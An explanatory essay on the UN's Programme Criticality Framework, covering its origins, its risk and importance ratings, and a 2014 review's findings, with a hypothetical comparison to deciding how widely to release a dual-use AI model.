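# Structured methods for deciding when a risky AI deployment is worth it

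## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

Some work does good but may also get people hurt, so someone has to decide whether to approve it, reject it, or allow it only in a particular form. Aid agencies face this decision when they consider sending staff into a war zone, and AI companies face it when they have trained a model that could help many people but could also help a few of them do serious damage. United Nations agencies have a written method for their version of the decision. They give the work a rating, called programme criticality, for how much it matters to the population it serves. They rate the danger separately, and accept more danger only for more important work.

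A humanitarian example comes from Darfur, in western Sudan, where 26 truck drivers working for the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, reportedly disappeared in the first three months of 2008. The figure comes from *Towards a Culture of Security and Accountability* (2008), in which an Independent Panel led by the diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi examined how well the UN protected its staff and buildings around the world. Stopping the trucks would have cut off the people who depended on them, but sending them as before would have put more drivers at risk. The options in between were to change the form of the deliveries, for example by using different roads, adding escorts, or making fewer trips with bigger loads.

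The AI example is a hypothetical company whose new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's technicians could use it to find and repair weak points in their own systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find them first and hold the patient records to ransom. The company can keep the model for its own staff, lend it to security teams it has checked, open it to the public with restrictions, or publish it for anyone to download. Each wider option reaches more defenders and more attackers. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System Programme Criticality Framework* (2016) covers only work that places UN personnel on site, so applying its reasoning to the release of a model is an adaptation.

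### Why the United Nations needed a method

On 19 August 2003 a bomb at the Canal Hotel, the UN's base in Baghdad, killed 22 staff and visitors and injured about 150 people. Another bomb a month later killed a UN guard and two Iraqi police officers. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led the first independent inquiry and described it in the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Chairman of Panel on Security of UN Staff in Iraq* (2003). He said that the UN had always believed its flag would protect it, and that few people had grasped how different Iraq was. He called the security system dysfunctional, saying that managers had not followed its rules and that the organisation had made poor use of the warnings it received. He thought better precautions might not have stopped the bomb but would have left the staff less exposed to it.

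A second panel examined who was responsible and found that officials had shown no serious intention of fitting blast-resistant film throughout the hotel (UN News, *Panel finds senior officials lax in ensuring UN's safe return to Iraq*, 2004). The film might have prevented many of the injuries from flying glass.

On 11 December 2007, an attack destroyed the UN offices in Algiers, killing 17 staff and injuring 40. The UN team there had been looking for new premises since 2004 and had visited and rejected scores of buildings, including the one it moved into after the attack. Brahimi's Independent Panel attributed this to a habit, in places without expert advice on blast protection, of accepting only a perfect site. Each refusal must have looked cautious at the time, but together they kept the staff in the building that was attacked.

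These two attacks drove the reform, although they were not typical of how UN staff died. Malicious acts killed 270 UN civilian staff between 1992 and May 2008. The panel warned readers not to be "hypnotized" by terrorism, because robbery, banditry and carjacking accounted for far more of the deaths than groups hostile to the UN did.

Throughout this period the UN graded danger with its security phase system, which dated from 1980. The system had five phases, each with its own protective measures, and the fifth meant evacuation. The panel described the system as moving in only one direction, from presence to departure. The grading was also open to pressure from governments, which did not like the UN to advertise that their countries were dangerous. UN News' *Panel on Algiers terrorist bombing cites dysfunctional UN security system* reported that a later inquiry found politics had "seriously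 compromised" the grading in Algeria.

Meanwhile, the UN was facing two opposite complaints. Its *Conclusions of the High-level Working Group on Programme Criticality* (2012), a report from the Secretary-General to the General Assembly, acknowledges that critics had for years called the UN inflexible and too averse to risk, and at other times had accused it of exposing its people to unnecessary danger. *Independent Review of Programme Criticality* (Haver, Stoddard and colleagues, 2014) adds that the complaints came from different settings, so both could be right. *To Stay and Deliver* (Egeland, Harmer and Stoddard, 2011), a study for the UN's humanitarian office, describes how too much caution kept aid workers inside compounds or capital cities, unable to work with anyone who needed them.

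On 19 February 2008, two months after Algiers, a committee chaired by the Secretary-General discussed how the UN could operate in high-risk places at all. It asked for recommendations from the Inter-Agency Security Management Network, the forum in which UN organisations settle security policy (IASMN, 2008). New guidelines on acceptable risk followed in April 2009. Gregory Starr, then head of UN security, summed up the change as a move from asking "when to leave" to asking "how to stay". Egeland and colleagues explain that the old approach began with the dangers and cut activities to fit them, while the new one begins with what the programme is for and looks for every measure that would let it go ahead safely. The *UNSMS Security Policy Manual*, issued by the UN's security department (UNDSS, 2017), still gives the goal of the security system as enabling UN activities while keeping people safe,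 and lists determining acceptable risk among its three principles.

The UN's staff union objected to the guidelines. It told Krastev, a reporter for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that it feared "potentially fatal effects" and that existing policy had always treated staff safety as paramount. It had reason to worry, since 31 UN civilian staff had died by violence or attack in 2009 alone. The Secretary-General's 2012 report offers a partial reply. It explains that the UN did not intend to stay whatever the risk, and wanted those who remained to work on the highest priorities. That should mean fewer people in danger for the sake of minor work. But as the union had understood, the guidelines were meant to let staff doing vital work face more danger than the old rules would have allowed.

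### The terms

The UN framework defines *risk* as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its impact:

risk = likelihood × impact

If a compound has one chance in 50 each year of an attack that would injure 100 people, the expected number of injuries is two a year. A better gate that halves the chance of an attack would reduce that number to one, as would window film that halves the number of people hurt. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination calls the first kind of measure prevention and the second mitigation. Ahtisaari's remark about Baghdad concerned mitigation. Assessors seldom have figures this exact, and the UN grades likelihood on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Multiplying likelihood by harm also gives the same result for one chance in 50 of injuring 100 people as for two certain injuries, though few people would regard those as equivalent.

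*Present risk* is the danger given the threats and the protective measures now in place. *Residual risk* is the danger left once all the approved measures are in place. If an agency has approved blast film for a building's windows but nobody has fitted it, only the residual risk accounts for the film. The two risks are the same when every approved measure is in place and working. When they differ, the choice between them can determine the decision. The UN's 2013 framework compared importance with residual risk, but its 2016 framework uses present risk.

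*Acceptable risk* is the highest level of danger permitted for an activity of a given importance. An agency might accept a danger for emergency surgery in a besieged town that it would refuse for a training seminar in the same street. In their glossary, Egeland and colleagues describe a threshold of acceptable risk as the point where danger becomes too high to continue, and mention only likelihood and seriousness as influences on it. Elsewhere in the same study, they say a programme may carry more risk when people's survival depends on it more heavily. The UN adopted this second version, which requires an *importance rating*, a general name for any grade of how much an activity matters. The UN calls its own rating programme criticality.

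A *dual-use capability* is a model ability that can be used both for protective or scientific work and for serious harm, such as the flaw-finding described above. The *form of release* is who gets the model and how. For example, a developer could offer the flaw-finder to vetted hospital technicians or put it on a public website.

*Safeguards* are measures that make misuse harder, such as a monitor that suspends an account when its owner starts probing a stranger's network. They include security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the monitor. Safeguards do for a model roughly what film and gates do for a building, so the distinction between present and residual risk also applies to them. A monitor that the company has approved but not yet switched on lowers only the residual risk.

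A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a company might set one at the point where its model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Such a threshold reflects the harm a model could do if misused and doesn't account for its benefits.

### What goes wrong when only danger counts

Suppose that every trip down a certain road carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal ambush. One car is taking vaccine to a district with a measles outbreak, and another is taking two officials to a ribbon-cutting. A rule that limits only the risk must allow both trips or forbid both, wherever the limit is set, because it doesn't account for the benefit of each trip.

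The first of these errors is hard to see from security figures. In Somalia in 2010, violent incidents affecting aid workers were falling. Egeland and colleagues attribute this to fewer international aid operations being left to attack, and note that fewer people's needs were met as a result. An agency that judged itself by danger alone would have counted the fall as an improvement.

The phase system shows the opposite error. In 1994 the UN added phase IV so that humanitarian work could continue while other staff moved towards evacuation. This took account of importance only crudely, because it favoured a single category of work and included no test of what belonged in it. Brahimi's Independent Panel found that by 2008 everyone took it for granted that phase IV activities went far beyond humanitarian work. Work that nobody had shown to be vital was going ahead at a level of danger that the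 UN had meant to accept only for saving lives.

The panel also found that officials had begun to use informal "half phases", which may be the most instructive problem for anyone designing such a rule. Officials applied the protective measures of a higher phase but left the official phase unchanged, because the accurate phase would have restricted the programme or, at phase V, forced everyone out. The panel thought their motives were decent, since they wanted to keep delivering and avoid a quarrel with the host government, but it also thought the practice was undermining staff safety and the system's credibility. The rule didn't account separately for the importance of the work, so people who cared about the work accounted for it by understating the danger, and the rating no longer showed how dangerous the place was.

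An AI company that decided by danger alone would run into the same trouble. If its flaw-finding model is over the limit, no one can use it, including the hospital technicians, and nobody counts the break-ins they would have prevented. If a slightly weaker model falls just under the limit, the company may build it into a novelty app, which adds danger without meeting any need. A narrower release eases the first problem, since the technicians can have the model when the public cannot. But whoever chooses that release has already judged that the technicians' work is important enough to justify some danger, and without a rating, others have nothing on paper to challenge.

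The cruder rule still has advantages. It is simple, and it protects the people exposed to the danger from other people's enthusiasm for the work. Once importance can justify danger, everyone with a project has a reason to call it important. Egeland and colleagues report that the UN's early trials of programme criticality caused controversy in some countries because each agency tended to see its own activities as critical. A company that expects to earn money from a release has the same temptation, and the stakes are much higher.

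## How the United Nations matches danger to the importance of the work

### From guidelines to a framework

The UN accepted that vital work can justify more danger, but it took about three more years to agree on how to identify such work. In February 2008 its security managers had less than a week to answer the request that followed the Algiers attack. They wrote in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the Inter-Agency Security Management Network* (2008) that the challenge would be to decide what risk is acceptable "depending on the importance of a programme goal". They recommended that the heads of UN organisations decide how much danger they were willing to ask staff to accept.

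After Brahimi's report, a working group drew up standards for protecting UN buildings against bombs, but the vast majority of UN premises did not meet them. In the UN Chief Executives Board's *IASMN Report* (2009), the security managers endorsed the standards as desirable but made their application depend on what risk was acceptable. Applying them everywhere would have meant strengthening or abandoning most UN buildings.

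According to the United Nations, the Chief Executives Board, made up of the heads of UN organisations, approved the acceptable-risk guidelines in April 2009. Field tests showed that managers needed a clearer way of deciding which programmes qualified. Haver and colleagues write that the High-Level Committee on Management, through which UN organisations agree common policies, responded in June 2010 by forming a working group under UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The group was to define four levels of importance and a common method for assigning them. After trials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Somalia, the committee approved the first Programme Criticality Framework in October 2011. Its four levels run from PC1, the most critical, to PC4, the least.

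The committee approved a revised version in March 2013, which moved the test for PC1 from an early step to after all the other scoring. In principle, the revision also compared importance with residual risk, but no step required anyone to compare an activity's rating with the danger where the work happened. A team could therefore complete the exercise without learning which of its activities were too dangerous to continue. Haver and colleagues recommended adding an explicit comparison.

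The second revision added it in 2016. Earlier that year, the Secretary-General's Policy Committee had reaffirmed that programme criticality was mandatory wherever danger was high or worse, and a new policy on security risk management had replaced the 2009 guidelines. The revised framework also required the comparison to use present risk. The UN Chief Executives Board's page *Programme Criticality Framework (revised)* (2016) still lists this revision as the current document.

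Some UN documents have not changed from residual to present risk. UNDSS's *DO and SMT Handbook*, a 2020 guide for the officials who take security decisions, still describes a balance between importance and residual risk. The UN Security Management System's *Security Policy Manual* (2024) uses the same term in its rule for very high risk. Even the 2016 framework has a footnote saying that, at very high risk, injury or death remains likely after all protective measures are in place, which describes residual risk. The 2013 text was also ambiguous because it defined residual risk as the danger at the current time, after protective measures. Officials who follow different documents could therefore disagree about whether to approve a trip when its armoured cars are still on order.

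### Rating the danger

UN security staff rate danger through security risk management, a process that dates from 2004 and now has nine steps. They define the area and period to be assessed, study the political and social situation, and find out what each UN organisation plans to do there. Then they consider who might harm UN staff through armed conflict, terrorism, crime or civil unrest, along with those people's intentions, their capabilities and what holds them back. According to the UN Department of Safety and Security (UNDSS), this analysis ends with "event descriptions", forecasts of how a particular harm might occur. One might describe gunmen ambushing a convoy on the road north of a town.

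For each event, the assessors grade likelihood and impact on scales from 1 to 5 and look up the risk level in a table from the UN Security Management System. The number before each level below is the product of the two grades:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Severe (4) | Critical (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (5) | 5: low | 10: medium | 15: high | 20: very high | 25: unacceptable |
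| Likely (4) | 4: low | 8: medium | 12: high | 16: high | 20: very high |
| Moderately likely (3) | 3: low | 6: low | 9: medium | 12: high | 15: high |
| Unlikely (2) | 2: low | 4: low | 6: low | 8: medium | 10: medium |
| Very unlikely (1) | 1: low | 2: low | 3: low | 4: low | 5: low |

Simply multiplying likelihood by impact would give the same levels. Products up to 6 are low, 8 to 10 are medium, 12 to 16 are high, 20 is very high, and 25 is unacceptable. An ambush that is likely (4) and would have a critical impact (5) comes to 20, so the risk is very high. If an escort makes the ambush only moderately likely (3), the product falls to 15 and the risk is high.

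The table rates a very unlikely event as low risk even if its impact would be critical, so a remote chance of a massacre gets the same rating as a near-certain but negligible theft. That may be tolerable for an agency whose worst event would kill some of the staff at one site, but it would be harder to defend where the worst event had no such limit.

The United Nations gives an activity the highest risk rating of any event that could affect it, rather than combining the ratings. A team that faces one medium threat and a team that faces six therefore both get a medium rating, although the team facing six is more likely to be attacked.

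Once the assessors have rated the events, they propose protective measures to the Designated Official, who is normally the most senior UN official in the country and answers to the Secretary-General for the safety of UN staff there. The heads of the local UN organisations, who advise the Designated Official, have at least four weeks to consider the proposals. The organisations must then put into effect the measures that the Designated Official approves. The importance of the work is considered only after that, at the eighth of the nine steps, and the ninth step is review.

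### Keeping the two ratings apart

The framework prohibits anyone from considering danger when rating importance, or importance when rating danger. Under the old phase system, officials understated the danger of a place to protect the work there. Now, someone who thinks a programme is worth a high risk has to argue that it is important instead of lowering the danger rating.

Under the rules, UNDSS, the UN's security department, takes part in rating importance only as an organisation with its own activities to list. Its staff may not comment on anyone's activities from a threat perspective. When security staff assess danger, they study the programmes to learn who will travel where, but they may not lower a danger rating because the travellers' work is important, such as delivering vaccine.

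The UN rates an activity's importance separately from its danger, but the separation is less complete than the rules suggest. Teams judging whether they can carry out an activity are supposed to ignore the security environment, yet the framework's suggested considerations include whether the government and the local community accept the UN's presence. UNDSS also counts this acceptance in the security assessment. Local hostility can therefore count against an activity twice, by lowering its importance rating and raising its danger rating.

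The instructions for PC1 also bring danger into the rating of importance. Teams should reserve that rating for work so critical that exposing UN staff to very high risk would be acceptable. This advice seems hard to follow without thinking about danger. It discourages careless use of the top rating, but it requires raters to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which the separation rules had reserved for later.

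When both ratings are ready, the framework matches them as follows:

| Present risk | Work that may go ahead |
|---|---|
| Low | PC1, PC2, PC3 and PC4 |
| Medium | PC1, PC2 and PC3 |
| High | PC1 and PC2 |
| Very high | PC1 only |
| Unacceptable | None |

The table sets the highest acceptable risk for each rating. PC3 work, for example, may go ahead at medium risk but no higher. Even within these limits, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination notes that it is often preferable to do the work where the danger is lower.

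The last row comes from outside the framework, whose own list ends at very high risk. UNDSS's diagram of the same scheme has "N/A" in place of an importance rating for "unacceptable" risk. "Unacceptable" is thus a *risk ceiling*, a level of danger that no benefit can justify. It occupies only one of the 25 cells that combine likelihood and impact. Even a food convoy that would save thousands of lives could not go with UN staff aboard while an attack with critical impact remained very likely. If the assessors rated the same attack one grade lower, as likely, the risk would be very high and the convoy could go with approval from headquarters.

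An organisation can set stricter risk limits for its own people. UN Volunteers, the UN's volunteer programme, considers very high risk unsuitable for all its volunteers, however important the work. It lets its youth volunteers work at high risk only on PC1 and PC2 activities, and only after UNDSS has cleared the host organisation's security measures.

The framework also has a gap at medium risk. PC4 work may not go ahead there, but the framework requires the importance rating only where risk is high or very high. At medium risk it describes the rating as beneficial. A team that skips the rating has no agreed way of knowing which of its activities are PC4, so it can break the rule without noticing.

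### Preparing the list

Rating importance takes eight steps. UNICEF still teaches them to its staff in a 75-minute course, which it says also covers how a security management team reviews the result.

In step 1, the UN team in a country agrees on the area and period the assessment will cover. The area should match the one in the danger assessment where possible, so the ratings are easy to compare. If the UN mainly delivers emergency aid in one region and mainly supports development in another, each region should have its own assessment. The period can be up to 12 months, or less if the situation is changing quickly or an event such as a national election is coming.

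In step 2 the team lists up to six strategic results, which are changes the UN as a whole is trying to bring about in that area. These come from existing plans, though the team can add one for something the plans missed, such as a peace negotiation. Each should describe a change in people's situation or in the services they get, such as "fewer children die of measles", rather than an activity, such as "hold vaccination meetings". The list deserves careful debate because every later score depends on it.

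Step 3 is to list the outputs the team wants to deliver. An output is a group of activities, such as all the UN's vaccination work in a province, that together produce a measurable change. The team should combine similar activities run by different agencies into one output so that they get the same rating. The list includes only work that needs UN staff on site, so it leaves out work done entirely by partner organisations. If a UN monitor visits a dangerous area even occasionally for an output, that output goes on the list.

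### Scoring the outputs

In step 4, groups drawn from across the UN organisations in the country score how much each output contributes to each strategic result. On the suggested scale, 0 means no contribution, 1 or 2 an indirect one, 3 or 4 a notable or high one, and 5 one that is essential to success. Before the groups divide up the work, everyone scores a few outputs together to agree on what counts as a 3 or a 5. They need a shared standard because the agencies are scoring each other's work and the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

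Some work matters only because of what it supports. A UN flight, for example, might carry surgeons one day and conference guests the next. The team can leave such services without a fixed rating and give each flight the rating of the programme it serves.

In step 5 the groups score how likely the team is to carry out each output in the agreed area and period, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They consider factors such as funding, available staff and passable roads, and can count past performance as evidence. The score does not predict whether the work will succeed. The Board suggests that the groups ask each other, "how do you know you can do this?"

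A spreadsheet then combines the two scores:

score = average contribution to the strategic results × likelihood of implementation

The highest possible score is 5 × 5 = 25. The 2016 framework does not include the cut-offs between ratings, but Haver and colleagues found them in the version they reviewed in 2014. A score below 5 gave PC4, 5 to 10 gave PC3, and 10 to 25 gave PC2. As described, the top two ranges both include 10, but a score of 10 counts as PC2 in their examples. The spreadsheet kept the formula and cut-offs in hidden columns to stop participants from adjusting their scores to get the rating they wanted. This also made it hard for participants to see why an output had received a surprising rating.

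Because the formula multiplies by likelihood, work that a team probably cannot do gets a low rating however badly people need it. With a likelihood of 5, an output needs an average contribution of only 2 to reach PC2. With a likelihood of 2, it must be essential to every strategic result on the list, and with a likelihood of 1, it cannot reach PC2. This makes sense for deciding which journeys are worth the danger, because there is little point in risking lives for a clinic that has no medicine. But programme criticality measures what a team can expect to contribute, so an important programme can get a low rating because it lacks funding.

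Averaging causes a more serious problem. In an invented province, the UN has six strategic results: less hunger, better health care, more capable local government, fairer courts, credible elections and more jobs. One output is food distribution, which is essential to reducing hunger but contributes nothing to the other five results. Another is a training course for local officials, which contributes notably to health care, local government, courts and elections. The UN is very likely to be able to deliver both, so both score 5 for likelihood.

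| | Food distribution | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the six results | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Average contribution | 0.83 | 2 |
| Score (average × 5) | 4.2 | 10 |
| Rating | PC4 | PC2 |
| Contribution after merging into three results | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 |
| Average contribution | 1.67 | 2 |
| Score (average × 5) | 8.3 | 10 |
| Rating | PC3 | PC2 |

On these ratings, the UN could send trainers into a high-risk town but could send food only where the risk was low. The food scores low because it contributes to only one result, and the average counts its five zeros as heavily as its 5. The training scores higher because it contributes a little to several results, though it is essential to none of them.

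The lower half of the table shows what happens if the team merges the six results into three: survival and livelihoods, public services, and justice and elections. If the groups still consider the food essential to the merged result on survival, the food's score doubles and it becomes PC3, although nothing about the food or the people who eat it has changed.

An output that is essential to one result, contributes to no others and has a likelihood of 5 scores 25 divided by the number of results. That is 4.2 with six results and 5 with five, so deleting one unrelated result from the list would also lift the food from PC4 to PC3. A single point for an indirect contribution to jobs would do the same. This gives agencies an incentive to find such points, and some did. A team should therefore settle its list of results before anyone knows how the outputs will score.

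Haver and colleagues saw the same weakness in the real method. They noted that election support, for example, might score only PC3 or PC4 because it served a single result. They looked for other scoring systems but found none that was clearly better. They advised balancing the strategic results carefully, merging them where that made sense, and assessing regions with different needs separately. That advice reduces the distortion, but the outcome still depends on how somebody words the list of results.

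The ratings are also hard to compare between countries. Each country's team writes its own strategic results and can adjust the contribution scale, but the table that sets how much danger each rating permits is the same everywhere. A PC2 rating for training in one country is therefore weak evidence that similar training justifies the same danger in another.

### Testing for lifesaving work

In Step 6, the groups check each output against two criteria, and an output that meets either one can become PC1 even if the spreadsheet rated it PC4. The first is that the work saves lives at scale and would have an immediate and significant impact on mortality. The second is that the Secretary-General has directed or endorsed the work for that situation.

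If the invented province is close to famine, food distribution should meet the lifesaving criterion. It then moves from PC4 to PC1, and the UN can consider allowing it in areas of very high risk. The training stays at PC2, so it is allowed only where the risk is high or lower. This order is far more sensible than the spreadsheet's, and it comes from asking directly whether people will die without the work.

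But the test corrects only the cases that pass it. Suppose the province is poor but not starving, and the food goes to a few hundred families who would otherwise eat badly. The distribution might fail the test on scale or on mortality and drop back to PC4, below the training course, because there is no intermediate grade for work that almost qualifies. The framework also does not set a number of lives that counts as "at scale", so the result can depend heavily on how the groups interpret that phrase.

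The Secretary-General's endorsement covers work that does not save lives directly but that the UN cannot put off. Haver and colleagues give elections as an example. This criterion does not fit well with the framework's definition of criticality as impact on the population, since an endorsement might rest on diplomatic reasons. The Board limits the criterion to a specific situation and a limited time. A peacekeeping mission cannot claim PC1 for everything it does just because the Security Council gave it a mandate.

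### Comparing the ratings and acting on the result

In step 7 the team reviews all the ratings, tries to agree on them, and submits them for approval. Step 8 compares each output's rating with the current risk in every area where the work takes place. The same output can therefore be within the limit in one area and over it in another.

If an output is over the limit, the organisation responsible can add protection until the risk is acceptable, or deliver the work in a way that keeps UN staff out of danger. Suppose the training course is due to take place in a town where the risk is very high, because an ambush with critical impact is likely on the road. The course is PC2 work, so it cannot go ahead there. An escort that made the ambush only moderately likely would lower the risk to high and allow the trainers to travel. Alternatively, the officials could attend by video, or the UN could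 hire a local organisation to teach the course, although hiring one would expose other people to the danger on the road.

The escort counts towards the assessment only once it is in place, and the comparison must include every event that could affect the trainers. If a bombing at the training centre would still put the course at very high risk, an escort on the road would not change the decision.

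In its guidance, UNDSS also warns officials not to accept unnecessary risk. An output within the limit may still be badly planned, for example if a team sends ten people when three could do the work. The permission table does not show this problem because it has no column for the number of people exposed.

### Who decides, and for how long

The UN organisations in a country rate the outputs jointly, and each must send someone senior enough to speak for its whole programme. The heads of those organisations then validate the results. If the country has a peacekeeping or political mission that is integrated with the other UN organisations, the head of that mission gives final approval. Otherwise, final approval comes from the Resident Coordinator, who leads the UN organisations in the country.

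The Designated Official decides day to day which work can go ahead. This is normally the Resident Coordinator, or the head of the mission if that person is more senior. So the official who approves the importance ratings is often the one who approves the protective measures and decides what danger to accept. The separation rules keep the two assessments apart but do not require different people to sign them. This avoids a deadlock between two officials with equal authority, but it also means that much of the protection against a biased decision has to come from the peer groups and the security staff, who answer to the official or depend on the official's goodwill.

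At very high risk, the decision moves to headquarters. The head of the organisation that wants to do the work must certify that it is PC1 and can go ahead at that level of danger. The head of UNDSS then gives or refuses final approval, so the person with the strongest reason to want the work done cannot authorise it alone. The Board expects such cases to be rare, because at this level the death or injury of UN staff remains likely.

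If the organisations in a country cannot agree on a rating, any of their heads can appeal to the Programme Criticality Steering Group, a committee of senior officials from 12 UN organisations and departments. Its chairs collect the members' opinions and propose an answer, which the members must approve by consensus, with at least 70 per cent of them present. The appealing organisation may be a member, and the procedure does not require it to stand aside, so in principle it could block a ruling against itself. By 2014 nobody had used the group of under-secretaries-general that previously had the job of settling such disputes. In a fast-moving crisis the steering group can also decide quickly which activities are PC1 and leave the country team to rate the rest afterwards.

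The ratings last for 12 months at most, after which the team must review them. If the team's strategic results are the same and its programmes have changed little, it can renew the ratings without repeating the exercise, but it must document the decision and send it to the steering group's secretariat for review. The Board also recommends that a small group of about five UN organisations in each country look after the ratings. This group should meet at least twice, halfway through the period and at the end. Any UN organisation can ask for an earlier review if it thinks conditions for its programmes have changed.

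Importance ratings need a full reassessment when the UN's priorities or the conditions for its programmes change, for example because of a famine or a new peace agreement. If only the danger changes, as when new fighting breaks out, the security staff update the danger rating and the Designated Official compares it with the existing importance ratings. Work that was previously within the limit may then have to stop, even though it is as important as before.

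## What reviews and audits found

In the first years of programme criticality, UN teams seldom made the comparison that could have stopped work in places too dangerous for it. They rated their activities, often after hard arguments, and then made security decisions much as before. Most of the evidence comes from a 2014 review of the framework by Haver and colleagues at the research organisation Humanitarian Outcomes.

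The reviewers had twelve weeks to cover the 15 countries where UN organisations had formally used the framework since October 2011. They concentrated on eight: Afghanistan, Mali, Nigeria, Pakistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen. They interviewed 152 people, visiting Kabul, Bamako, Mogadishu, Nairobi and Juba and reaching the other four countries by phone. They also collected 160 usable responses to an online survey of UN personnel and read the countries' ratings and security assessments.

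The reviewers were outsiders, but the framework's own steering committee hired them. UNICEF, which chaired the committee, had paid 59 per cent of the cost of introducing the framework. The committee asked for a formative review, which is meant to improve a tool while people are still learning to use it, rather than a full evaluation of its effects. Nearly everyone the reviewers interviewed worked for the UN. In some countries so much time had passed since the last assessment that few of the remaining staff knew much about it. The survey was voluntary, so its percentages may not hold for UN staff in general.

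The criticisms are more credible than the praise because the client had good reason to want a favourable report, and many of the complaints came from participants who liked the idea behind the exercise.

### Why most ratings went unused

In most of the eight countries, the ratings went unused after the workshop that produced them. The version of the framework then in force told teams to agree on how to act on the results but left the details to them, and many never returned to the question. The teams in Mali, South Sudan and Yemen took a long time to finalise their ratings or never did.

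Teams often lacked the risk information they needed to make the comparison. To decide whether a PC2 nutrition project may go ahead in a particular district, a team needs to know how dangerous that district is. Most of the security assessments that Haver and colleagues examined rated danger by type of threat, such as terrorism or armed conflict, rather than by place. If an assessment gives one terrorism level for a whole country, a team can't tell from it that the project could be within the limit in one town and well over it in the next. Two of the eight assessments had no detailed analysis of residual risk.

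Some teams brought maps of the UN's security levels to the workshop as a substitute. These levels grade the threat in an area without accounting for the protection staff have there, so they cannot show whether an armoured car or a safer building has brought the danger within the limit.

In the survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that up-to-date assessments with statements of residual risk had been in place when their team rated its work. The reviewers were sceptical and thought it more likely that the respondents knew a security assessment existed than that the assessment was good enough to use.

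In several countries, UNDSS gave a danger level only when an agency asked about a particular programme or activity. That makes sense where the fighting moves from week to week, because a country-wide assessment soon goes out of date. But it leaves the agency that wants to do the work to compare the danger level with the work's rating. The other agencies, which had helped to rate the work, may never learn that it is going ahead at a level of danger its rating does not permit.

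Security officials also disagreed about what the ratings were for. In one country, UNDSS told agencies the danger level and added, "if you still want to go, we will support you", whatever rating the work had received. The official who described this thought some of the ratings were wrong and did not want them to block important activities. In another country, UNDSS insisted that programme criticality "should play no role in security decision-making". The ratings therefore changed nothing in either country. Designated Officials, who have the final say, also had little guidance, since their 2012 handbook did not mention programme criticality.

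The UN's framework was mandatory where danger was high, but no one at headquarters had clear authority to insist on its use. Its secretariat was one person who spent half their working time on it. Facilitators went only to countries that asked for them, and a member of the team that introduced the framework said most of those countries asked after a crisis had begun. South Sudan's team did its assessment in a rush, with little preparation, five weeks after fighting broke out in December 2013. Most of the people interviewed there said the results had not influenced their agency's decisions. The UN spent about half of the $1.2 million it had planned for introducing the framework, partly because it did without a full-time coordinator.

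Somalia was the exception. Its security assessment gave danger levels by place as well as by type of threat, and the team considered those levels systematically during the rating exercise. Officials there also repeatedly had to choose among many requests to join a few convoys. UNDSS and the UN's humanitarian office made these choices together, using the ratings.

Scarcity does not seem to be enough to make people use a ranking. In Mali, the northern town of Kidal had limited facilities for staff, but the UN did not use the ratings to decide whom to send there. Mali was also one of the countries where the ratings were finalized late or not at all. Somalia, by contrast, had usable ratings and usable danger levels at the same time, and a reason to look at both.

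Allocating convoy seats is also easier than deciding whether the convoy should leave, because it needs only a ranking of the passengers' work. A team could rank that work perfectly and still send the chosen passengers down a road too dangerous for any of them. Agencies in other countries used the ratings in this more limited way. In Yemen, individual agencies consulted them when deciding which staff to keep in the capital, Sana'a, though the agencies had no joint process for this. In Syria, several agencies used the discussions before the 2013 exercise to identify a few high-priority activities and justify keeping staff in the country for them.

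Peacekeeping missions took less notice of the ratings than the agencies did. They had their own military assets and were used to more danger, so a low rating had little effect on them. The political mission in Somalia had to share security resources with the agencies, and Haver and colleagues thought this made it more willing to engage with the ratings.

### Why so much work received the top rating

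PC1 is meant for large-scale lifesaving work and work that the Secretary-General has specifically endorsed. Yemen's first assessment nevertheless produced more than 200 PC1 activities.

| Country | PC1 activities in the first assessment | PC1 activities in the most recent assessment by mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Over 200 | 13 |
| Syria | 35 | 7 |
| Central African Republic, Mali, Niger, South Sudan | Not reported | Over two dozen |
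| Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan | Not reported | None |

Haver and colleagues attribute the falls in Yemen and Syria to experience. Participants had believed they needed PC1 ratings to keep their staff and programmes, and later realised they did not. The counts are only a rough guide, because a team that lists every project separately will report more PC1 activities than a team that groups them, but regrouping alone is very unlikely to explain a fall from 200 activities to 13.

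People feared that the new exercise would lead to staff cuts or relocations because similar exercises in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen had done so. In Syria and Yemen, many also believed that donors would give less money to an agency with no PC1 work. The reviewers found no clear evidence for or against this belief. They did not interview donors because they had been advised that most knew nothing about the ratings, which is a reason to doubt that donors were using them. Even if the belief was wrong, it gave agencies a motive to inflate their ratings.

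One interviewee mentioned a further incentive, which was that a high rating could let an agency keep its staff in place and avoid the cost of evacuating them. Peacekeeping and political missions argued that the Security Council had told them to do the work. In Somalia, the UN's political mission tried to have all its activities rated PC1 on the ground of the Secretary-General's endorsement. The other organisations refused, and most of the mission's work was rated PC2 or PC3. The political mission in Mali settled for a top rating on activities that were "core to the spirit of the mandate". Part of the problem was that nobody knew how the Secretary-General's endorsement was supposed to work, or whether field officials could ask for it.

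Incentives could also push ratings down. Agencies in Afghanistan said they had avoided PC1 partly because they would have had to consult headquarters and give up control of the decision. Afghanistan's count of zero, like Yemen's count of 200, is therefore not a reliable measure of the country's lifesaving work.

Danger also influenced the ratings, despite the rule against considering it. Facilitators tried to discourage inflation by telling participants that PC1 work should be worth risking the lives of staff. Participants in Afghanistan and Somalia understood what that risk meant. Where armed groups had not specifically targeted the UN, the risk could seem remote, and participants may have been more willing to agree that the work was worth it. These participants included agencies that had recently taken few risks in the same country. Haver and colleagues concluded that nobody can assess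 importance completely independently of danger when the purpose of the rating is to decide how much danger to accept.

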